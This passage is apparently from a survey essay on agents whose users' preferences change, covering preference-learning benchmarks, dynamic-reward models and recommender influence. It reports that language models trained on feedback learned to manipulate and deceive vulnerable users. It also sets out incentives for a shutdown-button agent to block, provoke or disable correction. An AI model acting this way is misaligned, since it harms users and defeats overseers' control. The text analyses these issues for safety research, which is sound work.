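Liang and colleagues tested PAHF on two kinds of task. In the first, a simulated household robot fetched or put away objects for 40 users with unusual, context-dependent preferences. In the second, a shopping agent for 20 users chose one of three products or none, and a single unacceptable feature ruled a product out. The agent was GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model. Language models also simulated the users, though in the shopping task a fixed set of rules supplied the corrections.

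Each agent learned a user's preferences from feedback and then took a test without feedback. The researchers then changed the preferences, repeated the learning scenarios with different right answers, and gave a second test. The table shows the percentage of tasks each agent got right.

| Agent | Robot: first test | Robot: after the change | Shopping: first test | Shopping: after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
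| No memory | 32.3 | 44.8 | 27.8 | 27.0 |
| Questions only | 54.1 | 35.7 | 34.4 | 56.0 |
| Corrections only | 67.9 | 68.3 | 38.9 | 66.9 |
| PAHF (both) | 70.5 | 68.8 | 41.3 | 70.3 |

(The paper's text quotes 67.9% and 70.5% as results after the change, but its table lists them for the first test.)

In the robot results, the agent that only asked questions did worse after the change than the agent with no memory, because it relied on its outdated notes and rarely asked again. Corrections solved most of this problem. Adding questions to corrections made almost no difference after the change (68.8% against 68.3%, with margins of error of more than one point), but it prevented many early mistakes while the agent was learning about a new user.

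The shopping results are harder to interpret. Every agent with a memory did much better after the change, including the one that couldn't use corrections. Outdated notes can't explain an improvement of 22 points. The agents may have improved through practice, since they had completed a second round of learning by then. A group of users whose preferences stayed the same would have shown how much of the improvement was due to practice.

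None of the agents performed nearly as well as the first proposition might suggest, probably because one correction didn't reveal everything that had changed. In the shopping task, a correction named only the unacceptable feature, while the change affected the user's preferences for three features in each of ten product categories. In the robot task, the change reversed preferences about drinks, storage, temperature and several other matters. Even if a user changed only once, the agent had to replace many notes.

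Using GPT-4.1 as the agent raised PAHF's score in the robot task after users' preferences changed from 68.8% to 78.8%, a much larger gain than from adding questions to corrections. Changing how the notes were stored and searched made little difference.

The simulated users gave unusually helpful feedback. In one example, a user tells the robot that herbal tea is no longer their favourite drink and that it should bring coffee instead. Real users might fetch the coffee themselves without correcting the robot. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that PAHF doesn't explicitly handle inconsistent or mistaken feedback.

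### A new preference or a special situation

An agent that updates after every correction can do worse than one that never updates. Suppose the commuter wants brief answers on ten scattered mornings out of 100, when they are running late, and detailed answers on the rest. An assistant that always gives detailed answers makes ten mistakes. One that rewrites its note after each correction makes 20, because it is wrong on each late morning and again the next day. The proposition still holds, since the preference has switched 20 times, but its guarantee is of little use to the commuter. If the assistant can tell when the commuter is late, the note "brief answers when running late" reduces the total to one mistake.

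The agent therefore has to distinguish a stable preference from a situational one. PAHF's prompts include a check that looks for phrases such as "used to like" and treats "I like X when tired" as an addition instead of a change. The check depends on the user's wording, so the assistant could not tell from "Just tell me the platform!" whether the commuter now prefers brief answers in general.

*PairPref* (2026) is a benchmark for the same distinction. Each pair of cases has the same remembered preference, request and possible answers, but the situation differs, so that the assistant should use the preference in one case but not in the other. An assistant that always applied the preference would get half of the cases right but never a whole pair. The benchmark has 1,227 pairs, built from 45 preferences about matters such as food, films and shopping. The deciding context can appear as many as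 six rounds before the request, so the benchmark also tests whether the assistant takes earlier remarks into account.

A yes-or-no decision about using a note may still be too crude. *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) labels each preference as established, uncertain or revised. Its benchmark follows 250 invented personas through conversations of 10 to 14 sessions, with planned changes between these states. After one complaint about a long answer, for example, an assistant could mark the commuter's preference for detail as uncertain and ask about it next time, instead of deleting the old note. When a correction is ambiguous, this seems better than rewriting the note immediately, as PAHF does, although the user has to answer more questions.

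### Evaluators whose standards shift

The people who rate an agent during training can also change their standards. In *Pref-GUIDE*, Ji and Chen (2025) studied agents that learn to play three visual games while a person watches and continuously rates them from −1 to 1. Raters may reward exploration at first but later expect the agent to head for the goal.

As evidence, Ji and Chen show that nearly identical behaviour received very different ratings at different times, but lapses of attention could also produce this inconsistency. Their approach improved training, which is better evidence for it.

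Pref-GUIDE turns the ratings into comparisons. It compares every pair among ten consecutive ratings, which cover about five seconds, to produce 45 comparisons. If two ratings differ by less than 5% of the scale, it records a tie. It then trains a reward model on the comparisons using the Bradley-Terry model.

Suppose an evaluator first rates exploring at 0.6 and standing still at 0.1, then becomes stricter and rates them at −0.1 and −0.6. In the raw ratings, exploring late in training looks worse than standing still early on. But within each five-second window, exploring is always rated 0.5 higher than standing still. Comparing behaviours only within a window therefore removes the effect of any change in strictness that applies equally to all behaviour.

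They don't correct for a change in the ranking itself. If the evaluator first prefers exploring to heading for the goal and later prefers the reverse, the early and late windows contradict each other, and the reward model again treats the change as noise. Giving older windows less weight, as in NS-DPO, would be a natural addition.

A second version of the method trains a reward model for each of 50 evaluators and has all the models vote on every pair. People supplied ratings for five or ten minutes, and the agents then trained on the learned rewards for another 15 or 50 minutes. With the 15 evaluators who scored highest on cognitive tests, the individual version did better in all three games than GUIDE, an earlier method that predicts the raw ratings. With all 50, it did slightly worse than GUIDE in a treasure-finding game. Voting gave the best results overall and did better than expert-designed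 rewards in the two harder games.

Voting works well here because all the evaluators want the agent to win the same game. It would serve the commuter poorly, because 49 people who like detail could outvote the commuter's wish for brief answers. The reward model also stays fixed once the evaluators leave, so the agent can't adapt to later changes in their standards.

### What each method changes

Only some of these methods use reinforcement learning, and they differ in whose experience they affect.

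| Method | What it updates | Who is affected | Reinforcement learning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard RLHF | The model | Every user | Yes |
| NS-DPO | The model | Every user | No |
| PAHF | Notes about one user | That user | No |
| Pref-GUIDE | A reward model, then the agent's policy | Everyone who uses the agent | Yes |

NS-DPO starts from a reinforcement-learning objective but trains on recorded comparisons with an ordinary loss function. PAHF uses the terms "policy" and "regret" but doesn't train the model.

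Of the car's methods, PAHF is most like the preference-conditioned policy, but its input is a list of notes instead of a weight vector. The assistant can therefore change its behaviour at the next request, and a mistaken note affects only one person. But notes can't give the model an ability it lacks. Retraining seems better for changes that most users share, while notes are clearly better for a commuter who starts a new job or has to get to a hospital.

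Dated comparisons and notes don't record why a preference changed, so an assistant that had persuaded the commuter to want shorter answers would score as well on these tests as one that had only adapted to the change.

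## When the agent can influence the preferences it serves

To distinguish an assistant that persuades the commuter from one that only adapts, we have to decide which of the commuter's preferences to judge both assistants by.

If the designers judge the car by the weights the commuter ends up with, the car can score higher by turning a comfort-lover into somebody who is always in a hurry. Policy C is worth 6.9 a trip to the commuter at the ordinary weights, and policy A is worth 8.3 at the emergency weights, so the car gains 1.4 a trip. It could cause this change by exaggerating delays, for instance, or by driving fast until the commuter gets used to it.

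Judging the car by the initial weights creates the opposite incentive. If the commuter's priorities change and the car responds by switching from C to A, its score per trip falls from 6.9 to 4.1, so it would score higher by ignoring the change. If the commuter can overrule the car, the car has a reason to prevent the change, for example by holding back a message from the hospital.

Either incentive arises only if the agent plans beyond the change and some of its actions make the change more or less likely. Most agents in the earlier sections don't plan beyond the change. An agent with stored policies looks up the best one for the current weights, and the conditioned networks of 2019 learn as if the current weights will last. An agent that treats the weights as part of the state, as Buet-Golfouse and Pahwa propose, plans across changes. This is harmless if the changes come from phone calls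 the agent can't affect, but not if its own actions can cause them.

Suppose five trips with A give the commuter a lasting taste for speed. If the car scores each trip with the commuter's weights at the time, it loses 2.8 on each of those five trips, 14 in total, and then gains 1.4 on every later trip. The plan raises the total only if the car plans more than 15 trips ahead. If the car scores every trip with the final weights, the first five trips also score 8.3 each, so the plan raises the total as soon as the commuter's preferences have changed.

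### A model in which rewards can change

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe such situations with a *dynamic-reward Markov decision process* (DR-MDP). It has a family of reward functions $R_\theta$, one for each *cognitive state* θ of the person. The cognitive state includes anything that affects how the person evaluates an outcome, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. The transition function covers the environment and the person together:

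$$\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

In a dynamic-reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP), an action can change both the state and the user's preference weights, θ. Adding θ to the state of an ordinary MDP would also allow this, but that model is usually read as evaluating each moment by the weights at that moment. A DR-MDP doesn't specify which θ to use for evaluation.

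In their main example, a recommender can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob initially rates seeing them at −100 and being left alone at 10. After seeing one, he becomes a believer and rates seeing them at 100 and not seeing them at −100. If each step is scored by Bob's preferences at the time, showing him theories for three steps totals −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, while doing nothing totals 30. The best policy over three or more steps is therefore to make him a believer.

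Carroll and colleagues call a problem *normatively ambiguous* if no single policy is best under every reward function the person could come to have. Bob's case is ambiguous. The commuter's is too, because C is best under one set of weights and A under the other.

A second example uses the same rewards and transitions. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and she doesn't want an AI trainer to nudge her to exercise. Once she has exercised, she wants the nudges, even for times when she is tired. Many people would side with Bob's earlier preferences but Diana's later ones. Because the rewards and transitions are identical in the two examples, a rule that depends only on them can't agree with these people in both cases.

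One could object that the model omits what makes the cases different, such as whether the recommender deceived Bob. Carroll and colleagues accept that the description is incomplete, but doubt that designers could collect everything relevant for a system that can influence people in many ways. Their doubt seems justified for a chatbot or a social network, but a car has fewer ways to influence someone, and its designers could probably list the worst of them.

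### Eight ways to judge an agent

Carroll and colleagues compare eight notions of alignment. Several use an *inaction policy*, which stands for what would happen without the agent.

| Notion | Which preferences judge each step | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those the person has at that step | Rewards making the person easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | Those the person ends up with | Ignores all earlier objections to the influence |
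| Initial reward | Those the person starts with | Can lock the person in, or make them miserable later |
| Natural shifts | Those the person would have had under inaction | Gives up on improving preferences, and can still reward influence |
| Constrained real-time | Current ones, if they evolve exactly as under inaction | Rules out most useful action |
| Myopic reward | Current ones, looking one step ahead | Allows influence that pays at once, and prevents planning |
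| Privileged reward | One set that the designer considers correct | Somebody has to choose that set |
| ParetoUD | All of them, and none may prefer inaction | Often permits only inaction |

An agent that judges by a user's initial preferences can still have reason to change them. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would hate the life once he had it. An agent that serves his initial ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, however unhappy he becomes.

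Natural shifts would also fail the commuter, because the formula averages over all the preferences the person might have had at that step. If emergencies happen on 1% of days, the car evaluates every trip almost entirely by the ordinary weights, even on the day of a real emergency. The average speed weight is then 0.306, so the car stays with C.

Under ParetoUD ("Pareto-unambiguously desirable"), the agent first discards every policy that is worse than inaction under any reachable reward function, then picks a Pareto-efficient policy from the rest. In the car example, the result depends entirely on what counts as inaction. If inaction means driving with C, switching to A is worse at the ordinary weights (4.1 against 6.9), so the car must not switch even when the emergency is real. If inaction means driving with A or B, the car can't leave that policy either.

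*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) criticises this conservatism but overstates it by claiming that inaction always meets the criterion. Inaction always passes the first test, but it fails the second if another policy that passed the first is better under one reward function and no worse under the others. Even so, in three of the five examples for which Carroll and colleagues list best policies, the ParetoUD agent does nothing, and in a fourth it only keeps showing ordinary news.

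For the commuter's car, constrained real-time reward gives the most sensible answer in theory. The car drives with C on ordinary days, uses A in a real emergency and doesn't change the commuter's priorities. But the constraint is so strict that the car could never use A if a few fast trips made the commuter even slightly fonder of speed. A looser limit would be more practical, but somebody would have to decide how much influence to allow.

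Some existing training methods approximate these notions by accident. Carroll and colleagues liken training recommenders for long-term engagement to optimizing real-time reward, because clicks express what users want when they click. They liken RLHF to optimizing final reward, because people judge an answer after it may have influenced them. NS-DPO, which gives less weight to older comparisons, moves an assistant further towards users' latest preferences, however users acquired them.

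Comparing earlier and later satisfaction also requires a shared scale. If we multiplied the commuter's utilities at the ordinary weights by 1.25, every choice between policies would stay the same, but C would be worth 8.6 and the car would gain by keeping the commuter calm. The size and even the direction of the incentive can therefore depend on how the designers happened to scale the rewards. Carroll and colleagues note that such comparisons between a person's different selves are contested.

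### Planning less far ahead

A shorter planning horizon is an obvious remedy, since the car in the earlier example had no reason to encourage a taste for speed if it looked at most 15 trips ahead. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this point for real-time reward. They consider a person with two reward functions and an agent that can permanently switch the person from one to the other. If the agent can get a higher long-run average reward after the switch than it ever could without it, then influence is optimal over a long enough horizon, because the later gains eventually exceed any one-off loss from changing the person.

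But a short horizon can also make an agent ignore the later harm its influence does. Clickbait gets a click now but makes users distrust the recommender later, so only an agent that plans further ahead has an incentive to avoid it. Carroll and colleagues mention this as one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. Shortening the horizon therefore helps against slow manipulation, such as getting the commuter used to speed, but it could make a car more likely to exaggerate a delay if doing so improved its rating for the current trip.

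### Recommenders that move their users

Researchers have studied these incentives most directly in recommender systems. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) simulates users whose preferences are directions on a circle. The users choose from a list of items and gradually adopt preferences that they expect the recommender to satisfy. They choose less randomly when their preferences are in some parts of the circle, so a recommender can increase engagement by moving their preferences there.

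The method has four steps:

1. A neural network learns from past lists and choices to predict how users' preferences will develop. It doesn't observe the preferences, but assumes a known model of how they lead to choices.
2. The network simulates how the same users would develop under a new recommender.
3. The designers compare the result with "safe" preferences, either the users' initial ones or those they would have developed with random recommendations. The second kind stands in for natural drift.
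4. The recommender trains on its actual engagement plus the engagement its items would have earned from users with each kind of safe preferences.

A recommender that changes what users want and then supplies it scores well on the first part of this sum and badly on the other two. The table shows totals per user, averaged over 1,000 simulated users, with the true preferences used in both training and evaluation.

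| Recommender | Actual engagement | Judged by initial preferences | Judged by natural drift | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Reinforcement learning, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The unpenalised reinforcement-learning agent had the highest engagement, but its recommendations would on average have had no value to users with their original preferences. It shifted most users' preferences to one part of the circle. The myopic agent had a weaker effect in the same direction, although it never planned to influence preferences.

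The penalty worked, but engagement fell by 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28. Carroll and colleagues describe this loss as slight, but it shows why a company might not adopt the penalty voluntarily. The penalised agent's high sum is less impressive than it looks, because the agent was trained to maximise exactly that sum.

In practice, designers can't observe preferences. When the agents were trained only on the learned model of users, the penalised agent still had a true sum of 15.52, compared with 3.36 for the unpenalised one. The learned model's estimate for the unpenalised agent was too high, at 7.17, but its estimates still put the two agents in the right order. A designer could therefore probably use such a model to choose between recommenders, though not to measure how much harm one does.

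Carroll and colleagues designed the simulation so that manipulation would be rewarded. It therefore shows that an agent can learn to shift preferences, but not how often real agents do. The same limit applies to *SimUSER* (2025), in which language models played 50 users of a film recommender that offered only action and horror. After more than 20 pages of recommendations, the simulated users tended to rate those genres higher. This change may only reflect training text that says people come to like what they see often.

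### Evidence from language models and people

Training on user feedback can also produce manipulation. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) used reinforcement learning to train language models on feedback from simulated users, such as a thumbs-up. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. When only 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving appropriately with everyone else. At that rate, an auditor who checked conversations with 100 random users would have a 13% chance of missing every vulnerable one.

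These results are relevant to agents that use a user's frowns and sighs to choose policies, as Harland and colleagues propose. If such an agent also trained on these reactions, it could learn which users are easy to placate. A positive reaction doesn't prove that the user's preferences have changed, or that the agent has satisfied them.

Experiments with people show that conversation can influence decisions. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) cites short-term shifts in users' beliefs after everyday advice. It also cites work by Sabour and colleagues, in which agents with hidden objectives steered users towards harmful financial and emotional decisions without being told which tactics to use. The researchers had given these agents their hidden objectives, so the work shows that people can be influenced, not that ordinary training leads an agent to influence them.

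Field studies of social media have found smaller or less clear effects on attitudes. In *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025), heavier use before the 2024 US election made a young, liberal-leaning sample slightly more conservative, but the difference in policy preferences had disappeared by January 2025. The review *Opinion dynamics* (2025) describes experiments on Facebook and Instagram in which showing people fewer like-minded sources or fewer reshared posts didn't reduce polarised opinions.

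The experiments behind those null results could have missed a real effect. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) points out that a temporary change to one person's feed doesn't undo years of recommendations about whom to follow. People in the two arms of an experiment also influence one another, so the comparison can miss effects on a whole community. These are good reasons to doubt that the true effect is zero, but they aren't evidence that it is large.

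*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports the most relevant field experiment. A platform ran a temporary campaign for a social cause, and the recommender learned from users' responses to show them different content. Engagement remained higher after the campaign ended. The evidence suggests that much of the lasting effect came from the recommender adapting to users' behaviour, not just from persuasion. A brief change in behaviour can last because an agent keeps acting on it. If the commuter's car treated one trip to the hospital as a new preference, its fast driving afterwards could prolong a brief change in the same way.

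Theory and simulation have well established that an agent can have an incentive to change people's preferences when doing so raises its return. None of these studies found a deployed agent changing preferences for that reason. How often the incentive affects real users is still unknown, but the results with language models make it reasonable to test for it before deployment.

### Making an agent indifferent to the change

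One remedy is to adjust the agent's utility so that the agent neither gains nor loses when preferences change. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) analyses this idea for an agent with a shutdown button. The agent pursues a utility function $U_N$ until somebody presses the button, and then pursues $U_S$, which rewards shutting down. If $U_S$ gives too little utility, the agent has a reason to stop people from pressing the button, and if it gives too much, the agent has a reason to get the button pressed, perhaps by doing something alarming.

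They therefore add a correction to $U_S$ that depends on the agent's action $a$ before the button press:

$$f(a) = \mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{no press};\, a] - \mathbb{E}[U_S \mid \text{press};\, a]$$

In the car example, a change to the emergency weights plays the role of the button. The correction is 6.9 − 8.3 = −1.4, so the car expects 6.9 per trip whether or not the commuter changes. After the change, the car still chooses A, because subtracting 1.4 from the value of every policy doesn't change their ranking. The correction for a change in the other direction would be +1.4.

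This exactly cancels both of the incentives described at the start of the section. It also creates two new problems. Arbital's *Utility indifference* lists preserving the switch among the aims of such a design, but Soares and colleagues prove that their agent would not give up any of its score to preserve it. Suppose the car's microphone, which lets the commuter announce an emergency, uses power that lowers the car's score by 0.01 a trip. Without the microphone, the car would continue with C in an emergency, which is worth only 2.7, but the correction would rise from −1.4 to +4.2 and exactly offset the loss. The car would therefore switch the microphone off to save 0.01.

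The second problem is that the agent acts as if nobody will ever press the button. Soares and colleagues give the example of a coin toss that is worth 10 to the agent on heads and nothing on tails. Watching the coin has an expected value of 5. If the agent builds a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, heads becomes the only outcome without a press, and the correction gives the agent 10 either way. A car with this design would have a reason to alarm its passenger into pressing the button whenever traffic was bad.

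Soares and colleagues suggest that a different form of counterfactual reasoning might fix the second problem, but they consider the first harder because it comes from the balancing itself. They don't claim to have a solution. Indifference also treats all changes alike, a limitation that matters more for changing users than for shutdown buttons. An indifferent car has no more reason to protect the commuter from a scammer's false alarm than to pass on a true one.

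### Staying close to natural drift

Penalising departures from natural drift avoids part of this difficulty. If a relative's phone call makes the commuter want speed, that change would have happened without the car, so the car can respond without penalty. The penalty applies if the car itself causes the urgency.

It may be impossible to tell the two apart on a single trip, but the difference should be visible across many users. Suppose 1% of trips become urgent in ordinary cars and 3% in the new one. Over 10,000 trips, that is 300 urgent trips instead of 100, a difference that would almost never arise by chance. Car makers seem to have good reason to run this comparison before releasing an agent, though the two groups of commuters would have to be similar.

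The choice of baseline is harder to defend. Random recommendations influence people too, and preferences can drift naturally towards addiction or prejudice. A penalty for departing from the baseline would also count against a good tutor or therapist, whose purpose is to change people. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) tested five altered feeds on social media users, four of them designed to reduce political polarisation. A method that permits no influence would rule out such feeds along with manipulative ones.

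Soares and colleagues' more basic objection to penalties is that an agent that still gains from manipulating people has a reason to search for ways to do it that the penalty doesn't cover. They compare adding a penalty to fixing a toaster that burns bread by putting a refrigerator inside it. This worry is strongest for a very capable agent with many possible actions. A penalty could be good enough for a car that can choose only between three driving styles and a few messages, if its designers have tested the penalty on each of them.

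### Asking for a considered judgement

Kanwal and Tran argue that influence on preferences is unavoidable and sometimes good, so designers should govern it instead of trying to eliminate it. They divide preferences into layers, from short-term wants through practical goals and commitments to values. Their agent tries to improve a person's well-being within several limits. One is *reflective endorsement*, which requires that

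$$D_{\text{refl}}(\tau;\, \theta_T) \leq \varepsilon$$

where τ is everything that happened, $\theta_T$ is the person's final preference state, and $D_{\text{refl}}$ measures how much the person, looking back, would have preferred a readily available alternative.

By itself, this limit has the same weakness as final reward. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. The assistant soothes her worries about her health until she eats fast food without guilt. Alice ends up satisfied, so the limit permits an outcome her earlier self would have found horrifying. Kanwal and Tran also want to restrict how much a system may shift someone's preferences and beliefs, and preventing this outcome would depend mostly on that restriction.

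Another of their limits, *inner coherence*, restricts the conflict between layers and is meant to stop an agent from satisfying a craving at the expense of a commitment. But the measured conflict is low whenever the layers agree, whichever one changed. An agent could therefore stay within the limit by weakening Alice's commitment to her health instead of her appetite for fast food.

Asking people about their preferences also influences them. Kanwal and Tran cite experiments in which people liked a medical treatment better when researchers described its results as survival rates instead of the equivalent death rates. "Would you like to get there sooner?" and "Can you put up with a rough ride?" might likewise get different answers from the same commuter.

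One could instead use the preferences people would have if they were better informed and thought more clearly, but no designer can observe those. It would be more practical to ask the commuter twice, once on a calm day before an emergency and once well after it. If the commuter approves of the fast trip both times, the car's influence during the trip can't explain the approval. Either answer could still be mistaken, and the car could have shaped the commuter's views over the years before the first one.

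### The hospital trip as a hard case

A passenger who shouts at the car to hurry may be expressing a considered preference or only fear. Kanwal and Tran cite research showing that hunger, arousal and scarcity change how people weigh risks and delays. A person can urgently want something they would reject an hour later.

Temporary emergencies also produce odd results under the simple standards. Suppose the commuter has one emergency in the middle of ten trips and returns to the ordinary weights afterwards. The initial and final weights are then the same, and the hospital trip scores 4.1 with A and 6.9 with C under both, so by either standard the car should have driven gently to the hospital. Under real-time reward, A correctly scores higher, but a car that could keep its passenger anxious for longer would gain 1.4 on every extra trip, because an emergency trip scores 8.3 and an ordinary one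 6.9.

Much of this conflict disappears if the calm commuter wants the car to hurry in an emergency. In a DR-MDP, $R_\theta$ can depend on the state as well as the action, so the ordinary reward function could give fast driving a high reward whenever somebody is in hospital. Both sets of preferences would then agree, and even ParetoUD would let the car switch. An instruction given in advance therefore seems clearly better than a guess about which set of preferences should count, but it works only for emergencies that the commuter has foreseen and the car can recognise.

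Later regret also doesn't necessarily mean that the user's preferences have changed. If the chest pain turns out to be indigestion, the commuter may wish the car had driven gently, without thinking that it made the wrong decision. The commuter's beliefs have changed, but their preferences may not have. Carroll and colleagues think that a change of belief should generally not count as a change of reward function, but they note that current methods of learning rewards can't reliably separate the two. After the trip, the car could usefully ask, "Given what we knew then, should I have driven faster?"

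The person who wants speed may also have no right to decide. A teenager who has borrowed the car might claim an emergency to get to a party, or one passenger might demand speed while another has a back injury. The DR-MDP has a single θ and does not record whose it is, although Carroll and colleagues suggest that it could be extended to the combined preferences of a group. Inferring weights more accurately would not help, because the teenager really does want speed.

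When a claimed emergency is seriously in doubt, B is the best compromise between full obedience and refusal. The owner loses only 0.2 if the claim is false, and the car can ask for confirmation on the way. This assumes only speed and comfort are at stake. A demand to ignore red lights or pedestrians should require far stronger proof, and most designers would be right not to let any passenger make it.
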